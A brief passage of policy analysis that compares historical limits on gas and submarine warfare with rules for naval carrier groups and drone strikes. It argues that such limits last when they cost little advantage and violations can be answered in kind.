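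Those cases suggest that limits last when obeying them sacrifices little military advantage and the enemy can retaliate against violations. Gas gave little lasting advantage against troops with masks, and the enemy could retaliate in kind. The submarine rule took away most of a submarine's value, because the submarine had to surface and could not carry a freighter's crew. The carrier group's limits should hold, since they take an officer only a few minutes. The rule that drones may attack only launchers they have seen fire is less likely to last, because it lets the enemy shoot first. A commander who was losing ships would be tempted to delete it, and neither his enemies nor his allies could see the change in the software.
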